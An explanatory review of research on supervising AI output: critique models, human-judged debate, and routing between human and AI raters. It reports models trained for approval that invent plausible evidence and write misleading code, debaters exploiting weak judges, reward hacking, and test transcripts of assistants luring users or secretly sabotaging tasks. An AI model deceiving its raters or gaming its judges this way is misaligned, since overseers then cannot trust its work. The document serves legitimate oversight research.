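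The trained models invented more plausible evidence and kept their arguments for wrong answers consistent. In one case, the original model began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistake easy to spot. The trained models' programs were harder to read, so the students relied on running tests, and some incorrect programs passed every test a student wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27 per cent of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58 per cent, yet the original model's program failed the student's first test and the trained model's passed it. The students missed errors in the trained models' programs despite spending slightly longer on them.

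The models were small even for 2024, the evaluators worked under time limits, and the reward for programs was deliberately designed to imitate careless checking. Those choices probably influenced the size of the effect. Its cause is clearer, because Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answers were actually correct. Those models improved, and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

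Larger models can be very persuasive even without this kind of training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested how well people and AI systems could change strangers' views on British policy questions by text chat. The human persuaders were paid, and included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the questions, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. On a scale of 0 to 100, the debaters moved people's agreement 8.3 points further than a non-political chat did, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

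The AI's advantage over debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words at the speed of human typing. Without the limit, it wrote nearly 300 words at a time and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under the limit. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up.

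Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would help little in training, because a rating enters the data at once and stays there after the rater changes her mind. However, Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement on policy questions, which have no answer key, so their results do not show how often an AI could get a careful rater to approve a wrong answer. The AI also had nobody to contradict it, whereas critique and debate both add someone or something that does.

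### Models that write critiques

A critique model reads a question and an answer and writes comments on what is wrong with the answer. The rater can then check a list of suspected faults, which may be easier than finding them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model to review code.

OpenAI trained CriticGPT on people's ratings too, so it could have learned to write criticism that merely sounded right. The main safeguard was that contractors inserted subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, describing each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. The same contractor then compared several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractor knew of at least one real bug, it was easy to mark down a convincing critique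 that missed it. Contractors also rated how complete each critique was, and whether it invented bugs or raised trivial complaints. The researchers trained a second model to predict the overall ratings, and trained the critic to get high predicted ratings from that model.

Longer critiques catch more bugs and also contain more false alarms. To control this, the researchers had the critic write 28 candidates for each answer and picked the one with the highest value of

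r + λn

where r is the predicted rating, n is the number of passages the critique comments on, and λ sets how much extra length is worth. Raising λ gives longer critiques.

The contractors who competed with CriticGPT had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters who did not know who had written each critique preferred the model's to the contractors' in more than 80 per cent of comparisons on planted bugs, and in 63 per cent on bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself. The model also caught many more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues thought that the contractors lost mostly because they wrote shorter reviews and did not always know the software libraries involved. The researchers were sure that some people could beat the model, but the study tested the contractors OpenAI was paying to train ChatGPT.

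In the team condition, a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. Contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any. The teams' critiques were much more complete than those of contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. The teams invented fewer problems than CriticGPT but more than contractors alone.

So the team did not beat the better party on either measure, but it offered a better trade-off between the two than the model did alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model finds seven real bugs and reports six imaginary ones when it writes at length, and finds five real bugs and reports three imaginary ones when it is brief. A team that finds seven real bugs and reports three imaginary ones catches no more bugs than the model can, but no setting of the model does as well on both counts. McAleese and colleagues found this pattern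 on the bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. How useful it is depends on how much harm false alarms do, and the researchers said they did not know the best balance between catching bugs and avoiding false alarms for training.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of it not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who saw the critique agreed 24 per cent of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. A second contractor working without critiques lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6 per cent of the time. Part of the gap may exist because the critic had picked out suspicious answers, which is useful in itself.

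OpenAI did not train one model with critic-assisted ratings and another without, because of the expense, so the study shows that checking improved but not whether this produced a better model. A critic could also have consistent blind spots, and the model in training might learn to make the errors the critic misses. Wen and colleagues reviewed the methods for helping evaluators and noted that most studies had not tested them on errors that mislead people.

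### Two models argue and a person judges

Debate shows a person each argument along with an opponent's response to it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question, a person decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner. The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater that invents a statistic risks exposure by an opponent that knows as much as it does, and honest arguments should win more often, even when the judge could not have found the error alone.

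*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with people in every role, because the models of the time argued less well than people. The questions came from QuALITY. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debating team, had read the stories, but the judges had not. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine, so a round revealed at most 1.8 per cent of an average story.

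The judge gave a probability for each answer and could ask for another round. Her score was

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. The first part rewards honesty about doubt. A judge who is 80 per cent sure and says so can expect about −0.72 on average, and if she claims to be 95 per cent sure she can expect −0.92. The second part keeps her from asking for quotations until she has read the whole story.

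Michael and colleagues compared debate with advice from a single adviser, whom they assigned to the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of sessions with one adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46 per cent of the debates that led to a wrong verdict, the honest debater had overlooked an argument or a piece of evidence. With a single adviser, 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts came from the adviser obscuring the evidence. The researchers concluded that greater skill at arguing would make debate work better and single advisers more dangerous.

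Judges began close to 50–50, so debate helped them do much better than guessing. But an adviser who lies half the time is a deliberately harsh comparison. If a real model gave the right answer 90 per cent of the time, a judge who always accepted its answers would be right more often than the judges in these debates. Debate is useful when nobody knows how often the model is right, or when training might be making it less honest.

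When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than a single adviser. Michael and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for the difference to appear. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gives some support to this. In that study, language models debated before 30 human judges who also had no access to the stories, and more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Wen and colleagues had found that training for approval made unopposed arguments more misleading, so having an opponent seems to matter a good deal.

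### When the judge can see everything

Debate has helped most reliably when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. The judge then learns something new from every genuine quotation and can check it without any expertise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a review by Google DeepMind, notes that without such a hidden text, debate did not significantly improve on asking a weaker model directly. It also describes David Rein's 2024 experiments, in which models debated about code in front of people who had never programmed, with mostly negative results. These experiments are closer to real oversight, where a rater can usually see the whole program but has trouble understanding it.

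Two more recent studies used human judges and no hidden story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate helped people with strong and differing beliefs about COVID-19 judge 121 claims about the disease. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic passenger flight. They chose participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the subject. Each person picked one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again.

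Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent with debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs even without a hidden text. But the percentages are consistent with 53 of 92 judges being right at the end, which is not clearly better than tossing a coin. Five commercial models, all weaker than the debaters, got 85 to 93 per cent of the same questions right before reading any debate, far more than people did with debate.

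Combining several judges helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and weighted their votes by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. The 28 per cent of judgements in which people were most confident were right three times out of four. An organisation could keep those judgements and send the rest to somebody else, though one error in four is a lot for a training signal.

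The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

That difference matters because the researchers who have begun to train models by debate mostly use AI judges, which are much cheaper than people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and an AI judge decides. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly.) Carro and colleagues call their results the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on AI feedback. They also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning,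 but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. People and AI judges make different mistakes, so a debater trained with one kind of judge might be less successful at fooling the other, or might find new ways to fool it.

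## Combining human and AI ratings of AI output

A critique or a debate changes what a rater sees before she decides. Routing instead has the rater and an AI rate the same answers separately, then uses one of the two ratings for each item. The Swedish screening trial similarly used a risk score to decide which scans needed a second radiologist. Three studies of AI output, published between October 2025 and October 2026, tested routing and then combined it with assistance, in which the rater first sees something the AI produced. Rishub Jain led or jointly led all three, so they share many methods and are not independent checks on one another.

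### Fact-checking 1,918 sentences

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind had raters judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences that the company's chatbot had written to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking had already rated every sentence, and the researchers took their majority verdict as the right answer.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned the job from demonstrations people wrote. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each, copied out relevant quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. The human raters were 475 crowd workers from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and they could search the web too. A single worker was right 75.1 per cent of the time, and a majority vote was right 80.6 per cent of the time. (The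 study's appendix gives 84.7 per cent for the majority vote, which is still below the AI.)

Routing depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs that broke the required format, which left 33 on average, and used the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave that verdict, so if 30 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the confidence was 0.91. These figures were fairly well calibrated, meaning that the AI was right on roughly 90 per cent of sentences with a confidence of 0.9, for example.

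The researchers then used the people's majority verdict when the confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's verdict otherwise. This sent 280 sentences to people. The middle row below follows from the other two.

| Sentences | AI alone | People alone (majority) |
|---|---|---|
| 280 with low AI confidence | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| The other 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| All 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

Both found the 280 sentences harder, but the AI's accuracy fell by about 32 points and the people's by only 11. If s is the share of items that go to people, and h and a are the accuracies of the people and the AI on those items, routing changes the AI's overall score by

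s × (h − a)

Here the gain from routing is 280/1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points. Routing got about 30 more sentences right than the AI alone and scored 89.3 per cent, a statistically significant gain. The people's accuracy on the other 1,638 sentences did not affect the gain.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it did well on the same sentences they used to test it, which somewhat exaggerates the result. But other thresholds, up to about 0.74, also beat the AI.

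### Evidence without a verdict

The AI was less accurate on the 280 sentences than the people it was meant to help. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with an unaided group, using a separate set of about 72 participants for each. Eight showed different parts of the AI's output, which could include its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence. In the ninth, a one-round debate, raters saw one output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not.

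Only one of the nine made individual raters significantly more accurate on these sentences. It showed the search results and quotations but left out the AI's conclusions.

| What the rater saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

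(The 45 per cent follows from the other figures in its row, since the AI was right on 60.5 per cent of these sentences.)

Adding reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did much worse than raters with no help, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters over-relied on the AI even though the screen warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. On the sentences the AI got wrong, the verdict alone did not significantly lower accuracy, but the verdict with either a confidence figure or reasoning did. Raters seem to have trusted a wrong answer more when it came with an apparent reason to believe it.

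Quotations are different because they can be useful even when the AI has misread them. In the researchers' example, the AI checks whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. One quotation says that adults need 40 milligrams a day, and another that 100 grams of strawberries contain 58.8 milligrams. A rater can put these together herself without seeing the AI's conclusion, which might be wrong. The software also guaranteed that each quotation came word for word from a web page, so the AI could choose a misleading passage but could not invent one.

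Search results alone made no difference to accuracy and took raters the longest to get through. Debate did not cause over-reliance, but raters who saw it had the lowest accuracy of any group (64.9 per cent). They did no better than unaided raters even when the AI's verdict was right. They may have ignored the debate because it was twice as long as the next longest form of assistance. The AI had also never been trained to argue both sides.

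A bonus for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance either. In a further test, the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80 per cent right. With the bonus, unaided raters' accuracy on sentences the AI had got wrong rose from 61.4 to 67.1 per cent, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were still much less accurate on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus.

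### The 91.3 per cent, and practice

The groups in that experiment were too small for a majority vote, so the researchers repeated the evidence-only condition with 264 people. The majority verdict of these assisted raters was right on 84.5 per cent of the 280 sentences. Using these verdicts in place of the unaided ones raised the score for routing from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent, 3.6 percentage points above the AI alone.

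Some of this two-point gain may have come from practice rather than assistance, because the unaided ratings came from the first round and anyone who had taken part in the earlier rounds could join this one. A third round tested this by collecting unaided and assisted ratings at the same time, from raters who by then had more experience. Single unaided raters were right on 82.7 per cent of all the sentences, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round.

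| Combination, third round | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| Routing, unaided people | 90.3% |
| Routing, people with search results and quotations | 90.5% |
| Routing, people with the AI's full output | 88.9% |

Routing was still 2.6 points better than the AI alone, but the benefit of showing evidence had almost disappeared. Showing the full output, with verdicts and confidence, now reduced accuracy. Single raters who saw it were right on 70.0 per cent of the 280 sentences, compared with 74.1 per cent for those who did not.

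The practised raters may have learned to find good sources themselves, in which case the quotations might have added little. Jain and colleagues concluded that designers would have to keep adapting the help and the threshold as raters improve. An organisation that tested an assistant once, on new raters, could easily keep using it after it had stopped helping.

### Nine sets of questions

DeepMind studied one task, fact-checking, and had trained its AI specially for it. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a similar method on 1,886 questions from nine public or shared collections. These included graduate-level science, reasoning puzzles, questions about long stories, factual questions that needed a web search, and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving somebody. The model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, had no special training.

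GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times and reported its confidence each time. The researchers averaged the confidence of the answers that matched its most common answer. They used 40 per cent of the questions to correct these averages, by checking how often the model was right at each level of confidence, and to choose the routing thresholds. They tested the result on the other 60 per cent. They dropped one collection because the model correctly answered 98.3 per cent of the questions in it, which left 952 test questions.

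The AI alone scored 68.9 per cent, a majority vote of crowd workers 49.9, and the best of three routing rules 69.3. That rule's gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone came from four more right answers, three of them on questions that needed a web search, the collection most like DeepMind's fact-checking. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had about a 5 per cent chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result can't be distinguished from no gain.

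Routing could not have raised the score much. The person was right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so perfect routing would have scored about 78 per cent. Actual routing captured less than a twentieth of that possible gain. The formula from the first study shows why. The researchers picked out the questions in each collection on which the AI was least confident, and 122 of these were in the test set. On those 122, the AI scored 37.7 per cent and the majority answer of unaided people scored 35.2 per cent. People beat the AI by 11 points on DeepMind's low-confidence sentences, but here they did slightly worse than the AI, so sending them all of these questions would have lowered the score. The best rules kept the AI's answer on at least 93 per cent of the test questions.

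Confidence was least useful for the transcripts, where raters had to say whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. In one collection, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to get users to click a suspicious link or run code they could not read. In another, an assistant argued for false answers. In the third, an AI agent did an ordinary office task while secretly carrying out a harmful one.

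To test whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, researchers measure how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On a sample from all eight remaining collections, GPT-5-mini's confidence scored about 0.8. On the three deception collections it scored about 0.5 under all 39 ways of calculating it. On the transcripts of secret sabotage, the model was wrong about 40 per cent of the time and still highly confident.

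Better calibration cannot fix this. A model that is right on 70 per cent of transcripts and reports 70 per cent confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help to choose which transcripts a person should read.

### Two suggestions, or many subtasks

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the 122 questions where the AI was least confident. In one condition, raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's 37.7 per cent. Majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2 to 38.5 per cent, or 47 correct answers to the AI's 46.

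About two-thirds of the single raters' gain came from questions the AI got right, where their accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The second suggestion was meant to give raters an alternative, but they tended to settle on the first even when the second was correct. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving a rater a specific idea to look for in a long story. On tedious questions, raters sometimes used a suggestion to avoid checking.

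In the other condition, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subtasks on average, answered them all and rated its confidence in each answer. Raters had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of them, and could correct the others. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

This worked on some questions that can be split into parts. Compared with majority votes of unaided people, it got four more of the 16 long-story questions right, and two more each on the web-search questions and a set of very hard exam questions. But it got five fewer right out of 12 on graduate-level science, and over all 122 questions it scored 29.5 per cent, well below what people had managed without help.

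It got all 17 deception transcripts wrong, although majorities of unaided raters had been right on nine. Xu and colleagues found that the model had based its subtasks on the subject of the conversation. For a transcript about gardening, it set subtasks about the gardening advice and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Because the model decided what the rater would be asked, she could answer every subtask well and still have no way to report suspicious behavior. This is a poor arrangement for oversight, because the person may be there to notice what the model has left out.

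### Safety-relevant tasks

The most recent study, by Shi and colleagues, used 3,957 items closer to the work of overseeing AI. Raters judged, among other things, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, whether an assistant's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements, three for each item in each of three conditions. A vote among three unaided raters scored 62.5 per cent, nearly equal to the 65.3 per cent scored by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The opportunity was 12.7 per cent, so an oracle would have scored 78.0 per cent.

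The researchers then tried to find a practical substitute for the oracle. They measured the AI's confidence in several ways, including the confidence it reported and the agreement among five answers, and tried three rules for choosing between the AI and the raters. Across 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure, correction method and human–AI pairing, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the AI and the raters. Even this average overstates how well routing worked, because for each combination the researchers counted whichever rule had done best on the test items.

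Some combinations did help. When the researchers pooled the test items and took whichever answer had more agreement behind it, Sonnet's or the unaided raters', they scored 67.9 per cent, against 67.0 for Sonnet alone. The gain was statistically significant, but a perfect choice between the two answers would have gained about 12 points. Pairing unaided raters with Sonnet also added up to five points on factual questions, reaching 86.2 per cent, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.2 on the same questions without any people.

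Agreement among an AI's answers is not a sign that they are right when the AI makes the same mistake every time. On the unsafe robot tasks, the rule chose Sonnet's wrong answer over the raters' right one 39 times, because all five of Sonnet's answers agreed and the rule settled ties in the AI's favour. More answers from the same model would not have helped much in such cases.

Shi and colleagues also tried more elaborate routers. Some used the internal activity of a smaller open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, but none of these consistently beat the better party. Another gave a language model the text of each question and written rules about which kinds of question suit people and which suit AI. The rules came from the disagreements Xu and colleagues had analysed, in which people had been better at spotting emotional manipulation, for example, and AI at spotting sabotage hidden in routine work. This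 router scored about one point below the AI alone, a difference that could be chance. So the patterns from the earlier study seem not to have carried over to the new tasks.

### Help that removes the corrections

Shi and colleagues revised both earlier forms of assistance to discourage over-reliance. In one, raters now saw three suggestions from Sonnet in random order, without confidence figures. In the other, Gemini, which wrote the subtasks, had to state the overall aim and explain how each subtask served it. Raters still relied too much on the assistance. The table shows how often the vote of three raters was right, split by whether the model helping them had been right when it answered alone.

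| Form of assistance | AI wrong: unaided | AI wrong: assisted | AI right: unaided | AI right: assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three suggestions (Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% | 76% | 84% |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% | 78% | 89% |

Raters who saw suggestions corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors, but overall accuracy hardly showed it. Accuracy went from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent with suggestions and rose to 64.5 with subtasks, so the totals alone might make subtasks look like a modest success. The share of items that Sonnet got wrong and the rater got right fell from 12.7 per cent to about 7. Even an oracle that always chose the correct answer when either had given it could then have reached only about 72 per cent, instead of 78. A system that already has the AI's answer gains little when raters agree with it more often on items it got right, and loses a good deal when they correct fewer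 of its errors.

Records of the raters' actions suggest how this happened. On the deception data set, when Sonnet's favourite suggestion was wrong and one of the other two was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11 per cent of the time. On questions about different cultures, the subtasks arrived with 96 per cent of the answers already filled in, so raters mostly reviewed the model's work instead of contributing their own.

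In one item, a user asks whether studies have found that music has bad effects on hormones. The two candidate replies make the same four points, but one ends by asking about a film the user had watched. The user preferred that reply, and all three unaided raters chose it. Sonnet's top suggestion wrongly favoured the other reply, giving the sensible-sounding reason that the question about the film was out of place. All three raters who saw the suggestions agreed with it. Neither group had seen the earlier part of the conversation, which might have explained the film, so the unaided raters could have been lucky.

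### People and models make different mistakes

A second AI model could correct the first much more cheaply than a panel of people could, but it may make more of the same errors. Shi and colleagues measured how far errors overlap, using a correlation that is 0 if two parties' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. On the test items, an oracle choosing between Sonnet and Gemini would have scored 74.9 per cent, compared with 78.1 per cent for one choosing between people and Gemini, and 79.1 per cent between people and Sonnet.

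Unaided people were less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight data sets. This is an example of how a less accurate partner can be more useful, as described in the opening section.

Even so, people and models shared many errors. Unaided raters were wrong on 37.5 per cent of all items and Sonnet on 34.7 per cent. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 13 per cent of items. Both were wrong on 22 per cent, which reduced the opportunity from 21.7 per cent to 12.7 per cent. Assistance increased the overlap further, because people who see a model's answer tend to adopt its mistakes.

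The comparison covers only two models. It measures how much a person or a second model could contribute if a router always chose correctly between the ratings, and neither pairing came close to that. Deciding when to trust the second model would be just as hard for a router as deciding when to trust a person.

### Why the first study gained more

The fact-checking study had several advantages over the later ones. Its AI was trained on human demonstrations of the task, and the researchers could run it 50 times per sentence and measure how often its answers agreed. People did better than the AI on the sentences where agreement was low. Because the study had only one task, a single threshold could work throughout. The later studies used general-purpose models on many tasks, where a confidence of 0.6 on a science question may not mean the same as 0.6 on a transcript, and in the deception collections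 confidence was almost uninformative.

The studies also gave raters different kinds of help. The evidence-only assistant gave them something they could check. Neither later study tried this, though Shi and colleagues mention it as a promising starting point. Their own assistants' suggestions lowered raters' accuracy on factual questions by 26 points, probably in part because the assistants could not search the web.

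Some of the difference may come from how the researchers scored the results. Jain and colleagues chose their threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, whereas the later studies set thresholds on separate items, which is a stricter test. The third round's gain of 2.6 points is somewhat better evidence than the original 1.6 because it applied the same threshold to new ratings, though the sentences were the same.

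All three studies relied mainly on crowd workers. Xu and colleagues note that experts might have done much better on the science questions, which would have increased the possible gain from combining human and AI ratings. They also warn that some of the public questions may have been in GPT-5-mini's training data, which would make the AI look stronger than it is on new material.

The comparisons between assisted and unaided raters in the last study are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the three conditions in separate batches during July and August 2026 and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. Each form of assistance also came from a different model, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Two small data-handling mistakes also distorted the comparisons until the researchers found and fixed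 them. On one data set, the unaided group had about seven raters per question, against three in the assisted groups, which made assistance appear harmful because larger panels vote more accurately. On another, the software silently discarded a quarter of the unaided answers because of how people had typed them, which made the subtasks look better than they were.

The tasks were not a random sample of oversight work either. Shi and colleagues wanted tasks to which both people and AI could contribute, so they looked for ones on which an AI model scored below 70 per cent. They reviewed more than 40 candidates, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that the AI scored too high. On a test of spotting hidden backdoors in code, for example, it scored 95.8 per cent, so people could have corrected its answers on at most 4.2 per cent of the items.

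## What the cases share, where they differ, and what follows for supervising AI

Shi and colleagues had to search for tasks on which people could still correct an AI. The earlier cases are not a random sample either, because most became well known when a person and a computer did something impressive together. Comparing them still helps explain why some advantages lasted longer than others.

| Case | What the person added | What the machine added | How people recognised a good answer | Fair test of the machine alone? | How long the advantage lasted |
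|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving (SAM) | Starting formulas, settings, seeing that a formula mattered | The formula itself | Rules of logic, then a mathematician's judgement | No, nobody ran it unguided | At most about 20 years for proving the lemma |
| Route planning | Parts of the map worth more effort | Measuring and improving routes | Length | Only once a rival program appeared | Less than a year for simple tours; unknown where constraints are unwritten |
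| Chess | Openings, choice of engine, use of the clock | Calculation | Result of the game | No, nobody entered the winners' computers alone | Unclear; very small by the 2020s |
| Puzzle games | Large changes that first made the score worse | Fine adjustment and scoring | Energy score, then experiment | Partly for Foldit; no for Quantum Moves | About a decade at most for Foldit; none shown for Quantum Moves |
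| Recent mathematics | Questions, tests, a missing step | Examples, strategies, later whole proofs | Proof checker or expert reader | Rarely | A few years for finding proofs |
| Expert judgement | Sometimes, facts the formula lacked | Consistent weighing of the facts | The outcome, often much later | Usually | None on average |
| Assisted checking | Cross-examination, checking quotations | Knowledge, critiques, arguments | Answer key or planted error | Mixed | Large in 2022, seldom repeated |
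| Combined ratings | Corrections where the AI was unsure | Most of the ratings | Answer key | Yes | Small gain from routing; gain from assistance faded with practice |

### Four conditions

Four conditions might explain why some pairs of people and computers did better than either alone: the two make different errors, an easy test shows which answer is right, the person knows something that the machine's version of the problem leaves out, and the machine is not already much better than the person.

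If the parties make the same errors, choosing between their answers gains nothing. Even when their errors differ, the gain can be small. Shi and colleagues' raters could have corrected many of Sonnet's errors, but the routing rules captured few of those corrections.

A quick test, such as computing a tour's length or a protein's energy score, solves the problem of choosing between proposed solutions. This makes a person's help safe to accept but also easier to replace, because a program can use the same test to search on its own, as Lin and Kernighan's did with tour lengths. The test can also be wrong, as Foldit's energy function was.

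Knowledge that only the person has should give her a longer-lasting advantage, at least until she writes it down, because making the program faster does not supply it. Such knowledge may explain why Blattberg and Hoch's managers improved on a model's forecasts while Leli and Filskov's clinicians did worse than a rule, though nobody measured what the managers knew. SAM's user also knew about Bumcrot's question, which the program had no information about.

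The pooled experiments support the condition that the machine should not be far ahead, since pairs gained where people did better alone and lost where the AI did. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the AI was well ahead overall, but routing still improved on it because the raters were ahead on the sentences they were sent, and only the gap on those sentences mattered.

All four conditions come from the cases they are meant to explain, so it is not surprising that they fit those cases. A mathematical model gives a more independent check on two of the conditions, different errors and similar accuracy.

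### How far ahead is too far

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people and five image-recognition programs identify objects in distorted pictures. They then used a statistical model to combine the answers and confidence levels of two people, two programs, or one of each.

In the model, each party has a strength, which measures how far its confidence in the right answer stands out from the noise in its judgements. Call the person's strength h and the machine's m. The correlation ρ measures how closely two parties' confidence rises and falls together. The strengths of the three kinds of pair are:

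- two people: r(HH) = h × √(2 / (1 + ρ(HH)))
- two machines: r(MM) = m × √(2 / (1 + ρ(MM)))
- one of each: r(HM) = √((h² + m² − 2hm × ρ(HM)) / (1 − ρ(HM)²))

A stronger pair is more accurate, so the mixed pair does best exactly when

r(HM) > max{r(HH), r(MM)}

For Steyvers and colleagues, complementarity requires a person to add more than a second machine would. Other studies compare the combination with the person alone and the machine alone. That is an easier test, because in the Steyvers model the best possible combination of a person and a machine never does worse than the better of the two alone.

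According to the formulas, a person and a machine together do better than two people or two machines only when the machine's accuracy falls within a fairly narrow range. Steyvers and colleagues estimated correlations of about 0.33 between a person and a machine, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two machines. With those correlations, if a person is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions, the mixed pair is best only if the machine is right on between about 66 and 77 per cent. Below that range two people would do better, and above it two machines would. If the person's and machine's judgements were unrelated, the range would widen to between about 60 and 90 per cent. These figures are illustrations, not predictions for any real task, but they show why it matters how independent the machine's judgements are from the person's, as well as how accurate they are.

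Confidence also helped. On the most distorted pictures, a combination that used only the two answers was right 63.6 per cent of the time, compared with 74.8 per cent for one that also used both parties' confidence and allowed for the kinds of object each tended to confuse. The model learned to do this from pictures whose correct labels the researchers already had.

### Supervising AI without a score

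People who oversee AI usually lack such labels. They have no measure of an answer's honesty or a plan's safety comparable to the length of a tour. If they did, developers could train on it directly and would need raters less.

Confidence is the usual substitute. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives two conditions for complementarity: the parties make different errors, and each is more accurate when it is more confident. The second holds only loosely in oversight tasks. Shi and colleagues measured how well confidence separated each party's right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73, Gemini's scored 0.68, and agreement among the human raters scored 0.64.

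When nobody can tell reliably which party is right, an organisation has to be careful not to lose human corrections. One precaution is to record the rater's judgement before showing her the AI's. Shi and colleagues suggest this but did not test it, and Jain and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and others in which making an initial decision could reduce over-reliance. The organisation can then also see which judgements the AI changed. Routing afterwards does not undo the harm from showing the AI's answer first. In Shi and colleagues' data, the routed result was 7.2 points less accurate on the items Sonnet got wrong when raters had seen its suggestions.

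Organisations should also measure how often raters are right on the items the AI gets wrong, because an overall score can hide a drop in accuracy on those items. With suggestions, raters' accuracy on detailed unsafe plans for a household robot fell from 89.7 to 81.2 per cent, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. They approved more plans of both kinds, which does not clearly make them better overseers.

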